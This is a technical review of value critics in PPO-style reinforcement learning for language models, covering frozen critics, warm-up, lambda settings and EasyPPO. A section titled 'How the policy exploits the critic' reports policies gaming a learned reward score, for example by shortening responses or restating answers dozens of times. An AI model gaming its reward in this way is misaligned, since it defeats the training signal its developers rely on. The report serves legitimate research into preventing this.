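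Online critic training gets this information from new rollouts, which show how the current policy finishes its responses. The same reward model scores them, so they contain no new human judgment. In the example above, the prefix's value rose from −0.6 to +0.2 even though the reward for a right answer stayed the same. A trainable critic can learn this change from the new rollouts, whereas a frozen value model can only infer it from $\tau$.

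The claim is therefore true of human preferences but not of values in general. For values, it is exactly true at the last token, where no text remains and the value equals the reward. The value depends more on the policy when more text remains to be generated.

$\tau$ could supply what the frozen model lacks, but there is little evidence that it does. Huang and colleagues call the model "policy-conditioned" when describing the method and "policy-agnostic" when analyzing the results. A model that ignores the policy can't assign different values to the same prefix under different policies. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also suggest in *$V_0$* that DVPO may fail to tell policies apart when their responses begin similarly.

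For Llama 3 8B, the global value model picked the preferred response in 68.1 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 60.6 percent for the critic from a finished PPO run. On prompts from another dataset, the figures were 63.3 and 57.5 percent. These results don't show which model is the better critic, because picking the better of two stored responses is a reward model's task. PPO trained its critic to predict the current policy's average score, and testing that would require fresh continuations from the policy.

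DVPO's results show that a fixed value model can be good enough for preference training with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, doesn't seem to be the only reason this works. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.05, DVPO still scored 37.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above PPO's 36.3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest updating the value model periodically with new preference data.

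### A frozen critic in place of the verifier

*Unlocking the Critic* freezes its critic only after training it alongside an improving policy. In its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), the frozen critic replaces the verifier for math problems. Only this last stage is reward-free, because the critic first has to learn from verified responses.

The critic started from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a new value head. It trained for 800 steps, the first 30 alone and the rest together with the policy. The first 500 steps used 512 responses each and the last 300 used 1,024, for a total of 563,200 verified responses. Explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55.

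RFPO then continues from the policy at step 700 with the critic from step 800. The critic has therefore already trained on policies up to 100 steps ahead of the starting policy, which should delay staleness somewhat.

The verifier's rewards in this project are 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. RFPO replaces them with a thresholded version of the critic's prediction after the last token:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_\phi(s_{T+1}) - b(\ell) > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

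Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $b(\ell)$ corrects for a length bias, and $c$ is the threshold. The correction is necessary because the critic gave longer responses lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43 between score and length among responses to the same problem that had the same outcome.

To calibrate, the developer sorts 512 verified responses from the starting policy into ten groups by length. For right and wrong responses separately, the developer measures how far each group's average score lies from the average for that outcome, then takes the mean of the two differences as $b(\ell)$. Treating right and wrong responses separately preserves the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often.

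The threshold $c$ is then set so that the critic rewards the same share of responses as the verifier, 53.5 percent. At $c$ = 0.5215, their rewards matched on 93.4 percent of the calibration responses. This figure is slightly inflated because the threshold was chosen using the same responses.

Each critic checkpoint needs its own threshold. Across nine checkpoints from the same run, the best threshold ranged from 0.46 to 1.08. Between steps 200 and 300, the critic got better at ranking responses, but the share of responses scored above 0.5215 that were correct fell from 80 to 54 percent.

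During policy training, the advantage is $\hat r - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic supplies both the reward $\hat r$ and the baseline $V_\phi(s_t)$. This limits the harm from staleness. The policy takes no actions after the last token, so the correct value there does not depend on the policy. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline earlier in the response, and its errors there add noise but no bias. Errors in $\hat r$ are more serious, because PPO reinforces every wrong answer that the critic scores as correct.

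### How RFPO compares with supervised PPO

The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on three sets of competition math problems and the GPQA science questions after 300 steps.

| Policy | Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 40.0 |
| PPO | Verifier | 41.8 |
| RFPO, half of the responses verified | Verifier or critic | 41.3 |
| RFPO | Critic | 41.1 |

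RFPO came within a point of PPO, but PPO gained only 1.8 points. The policy had already been through 700 steps of reinforcement learning, so it had little left to gain and was unlikely to change enough to make the critic outdated. The result shows that the frozen critic could keep a trained policy stable for 300 steps, but not that it could guide a weak policy through a large improvement.

*Unlocking the Critic* tracked staleness by comparing the critic's rewards with the verifier's judgments. The critic's ability to rank finished responses did not decline significantly, but its threshold became too lenient. At the start, the critic rewarded 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more responses than the verifier would have. By step 300, the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points. When the verifier scored a random half of the responses, the excess was only 1.3 points. Refitting the threshold on a few hundred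 newly verified responses should also help, though the paper doesn't test this during a run.

The frozen critic also ranked responses from other stages of its training run well, with an AUC of 0.94 on responses from steps 100 to 200 and 0.96 on those from steps 700 to 800. This is good evidence that a critic can be reused across checkpoints of one model, but these results are for complete responses. After 512 tokens of a response, the critic couldn't rank attempts at the same problem better than chance, and its AUC reached 0.84 only after 4,096 tokens. Its predictions early in a response mostly reflected how hard the problem was.

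### How the policy exploits the critic

Both parts of the calibration were necessary. The table shows the results of training the policy on different versions of the critic's score.

| Reward | Response length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Fell 73% in 100 steps | Fell 17 points by step 100 and 32 by step 230 |
| Raw score above 0.6, as 1 or 0 | Fell 20% in 100 steps | Fell about 4 points |
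| Length-corrected score, no threshold | Rose 34% | AIME 2026 rose from about 21 to 29.2, then fell to 16.2 |
| Length-corrected score with threshold | Stayed within 13% | Stayed close to PPO's |

The raw-score run used an earlier policy and critic and a longer response limit, so its numbers aren't exactly comparable. A later run on the same models as RFPO used the score without a correction or threshold, and its responses also got shorter, by 35 percent in 87 steps.

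The option in the third row is the most appealing and also the riskiest. It peaked at 29.2 percent, above the 25.0 percent that PPO reached with a verifier, so the critic's score evidently contained useful information. But the policy then learned to restate its answer more often, from about 2 times per response at the start to 68 at step 250. A threshold removes the incentive to keep raising the score, because every response above the threshold earns the same reward.

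The threshold doesn't help if the new responses look nothing like the ones the critic was trained on. When *Unlocking the Critic* limited responses to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1 percent finished, and only 21 percent of the responses that scored above the usual threshold were correct. A policy trained under this limit improved on its training problems, but its validation accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent. At 4,096 tokens, with a new calibration, about half the responses were unfinished, but RFPO still averaged 47.6 percent in validation, compared with 46.6 percent for PPO under the same limit.

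Freezing the critic reduced the time per step from 582 to 421 seconds and the compute for 300 steps from 388 to 281 GPU-hours, a saving of 107 GPU-hours per run. Preparing the critic took about 939 GPU-hours, including validation. If the preparation had no other use, a developer would need nine runs to save that much compute. Here it also produced the starting policy, so only part of that compute should be attributed to the critic.

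### Critics that take the policy's record as input

A critic can receive information about each policy it judges instead of following one policy through training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a language model as the critic, describes the policy in its prompt and lets it reason before giving a value. The paper reports that even GPT-5 is not an accurate value model without enough information about the policy.

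According to *Le Critique* (2026), the policy gradient stays unbiased when the critic reads additional context, if that context meets the usual condition for a baseline. Essentially, the context must not depend on the token that the critic is helping to judge. The policy's results on earlier prompts meet this condition. But according to the same paper, too much context can make the critic's predictions worse in practice.

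The generalist value model $V_0$ takes as input 256 earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one, then predicts the policy's chance of solving a new prompt. A frozen language model turns the prompts into vectors, a small trained adapter compresses them, and TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, produces the estimate. When the policy improves, the developer replaces the 256 examples without changing the value model's weights.

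Zhang and colleagues built the training data from GRPO runs of three models, with about 247 checkpoints each. They compared $V_0$ with an ordinary critic that they kept training as the policy changed. The table covers prompts that neither had seen in training. AUC measures how well each separates prompts that the policy can solve from those it can't. The last two columns show how often each correctly predicts which of two checkpoints does better on the same prompt.

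| Policy | AUC, ordinary critic | AUC, V₀ | Checkpoints, ordinary critic | Checkpoints, V₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.71 | 47% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.69 | 30% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 51% | 84% |

The results suggest that a policy's record of past successes indicates how capable it is. But the ordinary critic is a weak baseline. Its mean squared error was between 0.27 and 0.58, while always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. It had probably memorized its training prompts. When test prompts could also appear in the training history, its AUC over the whole run was between 0.83 and 0.90, much closer to $V_0$'s 0.88 to 0.91.

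$V_0$ is also limited because it estimates the value of the prompt but not of the prefixes that follow. It can therefore provide a baseline for a whole response but can't show which step went wrong.

### Correcting a frozen baseline with fresh responses

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, test $V_0$ in actual policy training, using a version that they trained on data from a wider range of models. They don't rely on its prediction $V$ alone but mix it with the average reward $\bar v$ of $k$ fresh responses to the same prompt:

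$$\text{baseline} = w\,\bar v + (1 - w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{D}{D + 1/k}, \qquad D = \max\big(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - 1/k\big)$$

With rewards of ±1, the average reward of $k$ fresh responses has a variance of at most $1/k$. The formula keeps the frozen prediction when its distance from that average could be due to chance, and shifts toward the average when the distance is larger.

Suppose the frozen prediction for a prompt is −0.6 and the true value is now +0.2. If three of four responses succeed, $\bar v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.79 and the baseline becomes 0.27, close to the true value. If only two succeed, $\bar v$ is 0, $w$ is 0.31 and the baseline is −0.42. Four responses can therefore leave much of the error uncorrected. The full method samples up to 16 responses when the disagreement is large.

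Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems and report an improvement of more than 10 percent over GRPO. When the number of responses per prompt was fixed at four or eight, their method still beat GRPO with 16 responses at the same compute per step. With one or two responses, training failed to converge.

This tests reuse within a model family rather than on an unfamiliar policy, because the value model's training data included earlier runs of the same Qwen3 model, probably on the same problems. The comparison also omits PPO with a warmed-up critic, the alternative a reusable critic would have to beat. Training this version of the value model took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 5,100 GPU-hours, so it makes sense only for an organization that would use it across many runs.

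### When to reuse a critic

The safest form of reuse is to load a stored critic and keep training it. The new policy should belong to the same model family, and the prompts, reward and length limit should resemble those of the old run. A short warm-up on the new policy's responses then adjusts the critic to most of what has changed. *T1* moved its critic to a different set of terminal tasks, which shows that the prompts need not be identical.

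Before updating the stored critic, the developer should test it on a few hundred responses from the new policy. If the policy has improved since the critic was last trained, the critic's mean prediction will probably be too low. Positive explained variance despite this offset is a good sign, because a constant error is easy to correct.

Training a fresh critic on the same warm-up responses is also worthwhile and needs no extra sampling. If its loss on held-out prompts falls as quickly as the stored critic's, reuse has saved nothing, and the fresh critic carries no errors from the old run.

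Freezing the critic for the whole run is riskier and makes sense mainly when memory is limited. With a frozen critic, the developer should use $\lambda = 1$, keep a verifier or reward model as the source of the reward, and repeat the offset check every few dozen steps. If explained variance turns negative, the batch mean is a better baseline than the frozen critic. A change of reward or a large change in response length is a reason to resume critic training before the next policy update.

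## What warm-up does not fix once the policy starts to change

Warm-up fits the critic to one frozen policy. Each policy update then changes the values the critic should predict, so the fit gets worse unless the critic keeps learning from new rollouts.

*Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on alternative critics, also measures an ordinary critic over a run that began with 30 critic-only steps. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with $\lambda = 1$ and rewards of 1 or 0. The table gives the critic's average predictions on AIME 2024 problems, calculated by subtracting the published advantages from the rewards.

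| Training step | Average prediction, right answers | Average prediction, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (end of warm-up) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

At step 30, these averages fit a policy that succeeds 12 percent of the time, close to the starting model's 10.7 percent on AIME 2024. At step 300, they fit a success rate of 72 percent, but the trained policy averaged only 34.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the last measurement leaves out problems that the policy always or never solved. However, sampling 256 continuations per prefix also showed that the critic was too optimistic where the policy would probably fail, so its early accuracy had not lasted to step 300.

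### Separate λ values for the critic and the policy

The critic's own $\lambda$ is the most important setting for keeping the benefit of warm-up. If it drops from 1 to 0.95 when policy training begins, the critic learns the values of early tokens mostly from its own old predictions, so its estimates for those tokens change little while the policy changes.

A low critic $\lambda$ can also hide this problem in the logs. When *Best Practice Critic Optimization* used 0.99 for the critic's targets, explained variance rose quickly toward 1 while policy training remained unstable. For a token 1,000 tokens before the end, the critic's own predictions make up more than 99.99 percent of such a target, so the critic can fit it closely without predicting the reward well. Explained variance should always be computed against the observed returns.

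The policy can use a lower $\lambda$ than the critic, a separation that Yuan and colleagues call decoupled GAE. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, their scores in percent varied with the policy's $\lambda$ as follows:

| Benchmark | Policy λ = 0.9 | Policy λ = 0.95 | Policy λ = 0.99 | Policy λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
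| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

They recommend at least 0.95 but less than 1. The choice between 0.95 and 0.99 hardly matters here, since each does better on two of the four measures.

VC-PPO scored 41.9 percent on the AIME when the policy and critic used separate values of λ for advantage estimation, and 29.4 percent when they shared one. If the shared value was 1, as that run's scores suggest, the gap is due to noisy policy updates rather than a critic that learns from its own predictions.

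*VAPO* tested removing the separate $\lambda$ values for the critic and the policy, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 60 to 33. The paper attributes the drop to the reward signal decaying over long responses. That explanation only makes sense if the critic's $\lambda$ was below 1, which seems to be the case this test covers. The critic in this run had still gone through the 50-step warm-up, so warm-up did not make up for bad targets afterward.

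The evidence for a critic $\lambda$ of 1 is consistent, but the best value for the policy differs between projects. *Start Classifying* found that 1 worked best for the policy too, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. A policy $\lambda$ of 1 is the safer first choice, because the critic's errors then add no bias. Lowering it makes sense if training is stable but slow and the critic has passed the checks by token position.

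### Does an arbitrary value function leave the gradient unbiased?

Yuan and colleagues justify the separation with a stronger claim: an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation splits the advantage into two parts:

$$\hat A_t = \Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R\Big] - V(s_t)$$

They then drop $V(s_t)$. This step is correct because $V(s_t)$ is only a baseline. But the brackets still contain predictions for later prefixes, which bias the gradient if they are wrong. The claim holds at $\lambda = 1$, where the sum disappears and only $R$ remains in the brackets.

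Whatever $\lambda$ the policy uses, training the critic with a different one adds no bias in itself, because the policy gradient depends on the critic's predictions and not on how the critic learned them. This narrower claim is enough for Decoupled GAE, so the stronger one isn't necessary.

The earlier example of a policy that has just learned to solve a problem by substitution shows how much the bias can matter. The substitution now succeeds 90 percent of the time and the direct calculation 30 percent, but an outdated critic still assumes 10 and 30 percent. Suppose the critic keeps predicting these old values until the end of the response. PPO then favors the substitution only if the reward's weight, $\lambda^{T-t}$, is above one quarter. For a response of 10,000 tokens, this gives:

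| Policy λ | Maximum distance from the end at which PPO favors the substitution |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 27 tokens |
| 0.99 | About 140 tokens |
| 0.998 (the rule in *VAPO*) | About 690 tokens |
| 0.99975 (the rule in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*) | About 5,500 tokens |
| 1 | Any distance |

Both length-adaptive rules set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ in *VAPO* and 0.4 in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. In practice, PPO can recover sooner than the table suggests, because the critic keeps learning and the text often shows before the end whether a method is working.

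### Collapse after a warm-up in EasyPPO

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that PPO runs can collapse even after a critic warm-up. They trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on three tasks: FrontierCS, which contains open-ended programming problems with graded scores; math, with AIME 2024 used for validation; and Search-R1, in which the model answers questions after several rounds of searching.

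All five methods began with 30 critic-only steps. Over the 200 to 300 updates that followed, each of the four baselines collapsed on at least one task, while EasyPPO stayed stable on all three. The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, policy skips truncated responses | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
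| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's gains over PPO were 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. Each score comes from a single run, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there could easily be due to chance. Best scores also don't show later collapses, such as on Search-R1, where all the baselines except HL-Gauss PPO fell to nearly zero on all seven validation sets.

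#### Truncated responses

Zhou and colleagues trace critic instability to two causes. One is how training treats responses that hit the length limit. Developers often leave these responses out because their rewards are noisy, since an unfinished solution might have turned out right. In GRPO this affects only the policy, but in PPO, leaving them out of critic training as well makes the critic predict the average return of completed responses only.

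If neither the policy nor the critic is trained on truncated responses, the policy has no incentive to finish. Suppose one way of reasoning completes 90 percent of responses and gets half of those right, while another completes 30 percent and gets 60 percent of those right. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect or truncated one, they earn 0.45 and 0.18 on average. If truncated responses are excluded, PPO shifts the policy toward the second, because the averages become 0.50 and 0.60.

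On FrontierCS, the average reward of completed responses rose, but almost all responses ended up truncated and the overall reward stayed low. A longer warm-up wouldn't have helped, because the critic was accurately learning the wrong target.

EasyPPO leaves truncated responses out of the policy update but keeps them in critic training. If $C$ means that the response is complete, the average policy gradient for a prompt becomes

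$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

The second term rewards finishing whenever completed responses score better than average. In the example, its coefficient is 0.05 for the first way of reasoning and 0.42 for the second, so it rewards finishing more strongly where truncation is more common. The update still has some bias, which shrinks toward zero as truncation becomes rare.

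This change alone was not enough. On FrontierCS, it gave the best results of the three filtering methods, but reward still dropped sharply near step 160. On the math task, training later collapsed. All four baselines included truncated responses in critic training, so the mistake of excluding them can't explain why the baselines collapsed.

#### Noisy prompts and gradient clipping

The other cause is that some prompts have much more variable returns than others. For a critic with a linear head, the average squared size of the head's gradient at a prefix is

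$$\lVert h \rVert^2 \Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\Big]$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. Training reduces the first term in the brackets but not the second. Even a perfect critic therefore gets gradients six times as large from a prompt whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 as from one with 0.05. These gradients average out over many batches, but a few noisy prompts can dominate any single one.

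Warm-up does not remove this problem and may expose it, since noise makes up a larger share of the gradient once the critic's predictions are good. On FrontierCS, Zhou and colleagues found that noisier prompts produced larger gradients. This pattern was stronger at steps 60 and 90 than at step 30, when warm-up ended. It was less regular on the math task.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so the method sets a minimum, which is 0.25 for rewards of ±1 and 16 responses per prompt.

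The same responses set the weights and train the critic, which can bias its predictions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time. A group of 16 responses that all fail then gets about twice the weight of a group with one success. Over many groups, the critic would learn a success rate of about 3 percent. This error is small, and it doesn't bias the policy at $\lambda = 1$, the value EasyPPO uses.

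EasyPPO's third change splits each batch of 512 responses into four mini-batches of 128 for the critic. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, so one extreme response can shrink the update from everything in its mini-batch. The split confines this effect to 128 responses instead of all 512.

Smaller mini-batches also average out less noise, so using them depends on the weighting. Without the weighting, performance on FrontierCS dropped and then recovered with one mini-batch, but collapsed permanently with four. With the weighting, training was stable in both cases. For a developer who wants to try only one part of EasyPPO on tasks with graded scores, the weighting is therefore the part to start with.

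#### Was the warm-up really the same?

All methods used the same number of responses for warm-up, but EasyPPO made four critic updates per batch and the baselines made one, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 30 steps, EasyPPO's critic therefore got 120 updates and the baselines' critics got 30. The original *VAPO* warm-up had about 800, counted the same way.

The difference was even larger on the math task, where the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 20 updates. This ramp took up two-thirds of the baselines' warm-up but only a sixth of EasyPPO's. Some baselines may have started policy training with a badly undertrained critic.

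The FrontierCS ablation partly addresses this concern, because the weighting stabilized training even with one critic update per batch. The other two tasks have no such test. Zhou and colleagues also didn't vary the length of the warm-up, so their results show that a short warm-up can fail to protect a run, but not whether a longer one would also fail.

The FrontierCS runs were repeated with three different critic initializations, both for EasyPPO and for the strongest baseline, PPO with truncated responses left out of policy updates. Two of the three baseline runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. If the method made no difference, two collapses among six runs would both occur in the baseline one time in five, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

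The same test suggests that a run's outcome can depend on luck even after a warm-up. It doesn't show whether the critic's initial weights were responsible, because other details, such as the number of GPUs, also varied. It also didn't compare starting the critic from a reward model, an SFT model and a base model.

### Categorical critics

*Start Classifying* changes how the critic represents its prediction. HL-Gauss PPO, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins. The critic assigns a probability to each bin, and its value is the average of the bin centers weighted by these probabilities. The critic's training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The policy update doesn't change.

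This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five math competitions from 15.9 to 18.7 percent. Accuracy was only 14.9 percent with the same bins but all the target probability in one of them, so the number of outputs alone doesn't explain the gain.

The categorical critic also became less overconfident. At step 300, its average prediction for wrong answers was 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary critic. A calibrated critic's advantages average zero, so at a success rate $p$ the average penalty for failure should be $p/(1-p)$ times the average bonus for success. *Start Classifying* presents equally large advantages for successes and failures as the ideal, which is right only for a policy that succeeds half the time. The comparison with 256 sampled continuations per prefix is better evidence, and in it the categorical critic's Brier score, a measure of squared error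 in predicted probabilities, was 19 percent lower.

All versions had a 30-step warm-up and a critic that started from the same pretrained model as the policy. The paper doesn't test other starting checkpoints or a run without warm-up. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, HL-Gauss PPO collapsed on FrontierCS, so a categorical output doesn't guarantee stability.

### Bounded values and raw advantages

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* limits the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. If $z$ is the output of the linear head, the value is

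$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big)$$

This also limits the damage from a poor initialization. With rewards of ±1, a head initialized to zero predicts 0. A head copied from a reward model that outputs −4.87 predicts −0.87, which is still too low for most prompts but lies between −1 and 1.

The method also stops dividing advantages by their standard deviation. As the policy nears the best score it can reach, correct advantages shrink, and updates should too. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05, dividing by it multiplies the remaining advantages, which are mostly noise, by 20.

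The paper first tested its changes on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, where a sound method should reach nearly full reward. It reports that critic warm-up had no benefit here, but gives no scores. This result is consistent with the 49-point loss in *VAPO* because the conditions were much milder. The initial setup used $\lambda = 1$, and the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's.

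In the larger experiments, every method with a critic warmed it up for 15 iterations. The baseline used separate $\lambda$ values and the length-adaptive rule, but kept the unbounded head and normalized advantages. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the baseline's accuracy on AIME 2025 stopped improving after the first 100 steps, while the full method's rose substantially higher. Since the warm-up was the same, the difference must come from how training continued afterward. The paper doesn't compare starting checkpoints for the critic.

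Another change gives the critic information that the policy doesn't see, such as the reference answer. On about 40,000 math problems, this improved both the critic's predictions and the policy's accuracy. On the small set, validation scores rose faster but also began to fall earlier. If the critic will see the answer during PPO, the developer should include it during warm-up too, so that the critic doesn't have to adapt to a new input format when policy training begins.

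### A critic for very long reasoning

JustRL II adds a critic to GRPO for small models that reason over up to 128,000 tokens. The MiniCPM RL Team found that training often improved at first and then got worse. The team attributes this to unsuitable training data and to GRPO's group average, which gives little information about individual tokens in a very long response. It doesn't discuss warm-up or the critic's starting weights when explaining why it added a critic.

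According to Zhou and colleagues, JustRL II leaves the length penalty out of critic training. The critic then predicts only the task reward, so a developer could change the penalty during a run without making the critic's training out of date. At $\lambda = 1$, the missing penalty only shifts the baseline and adds no bias. At a lower $\lambda$, the omission matters more because the critic's later predictions ignore the penalty for continuing.

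OpenBMB's *JustRL-II Base Model* is the checkpoint where the project's math training began. Other groups can use it to compare critic starting points and warm-up lengths on the same policy, at response lengths that no published comparison has covered.
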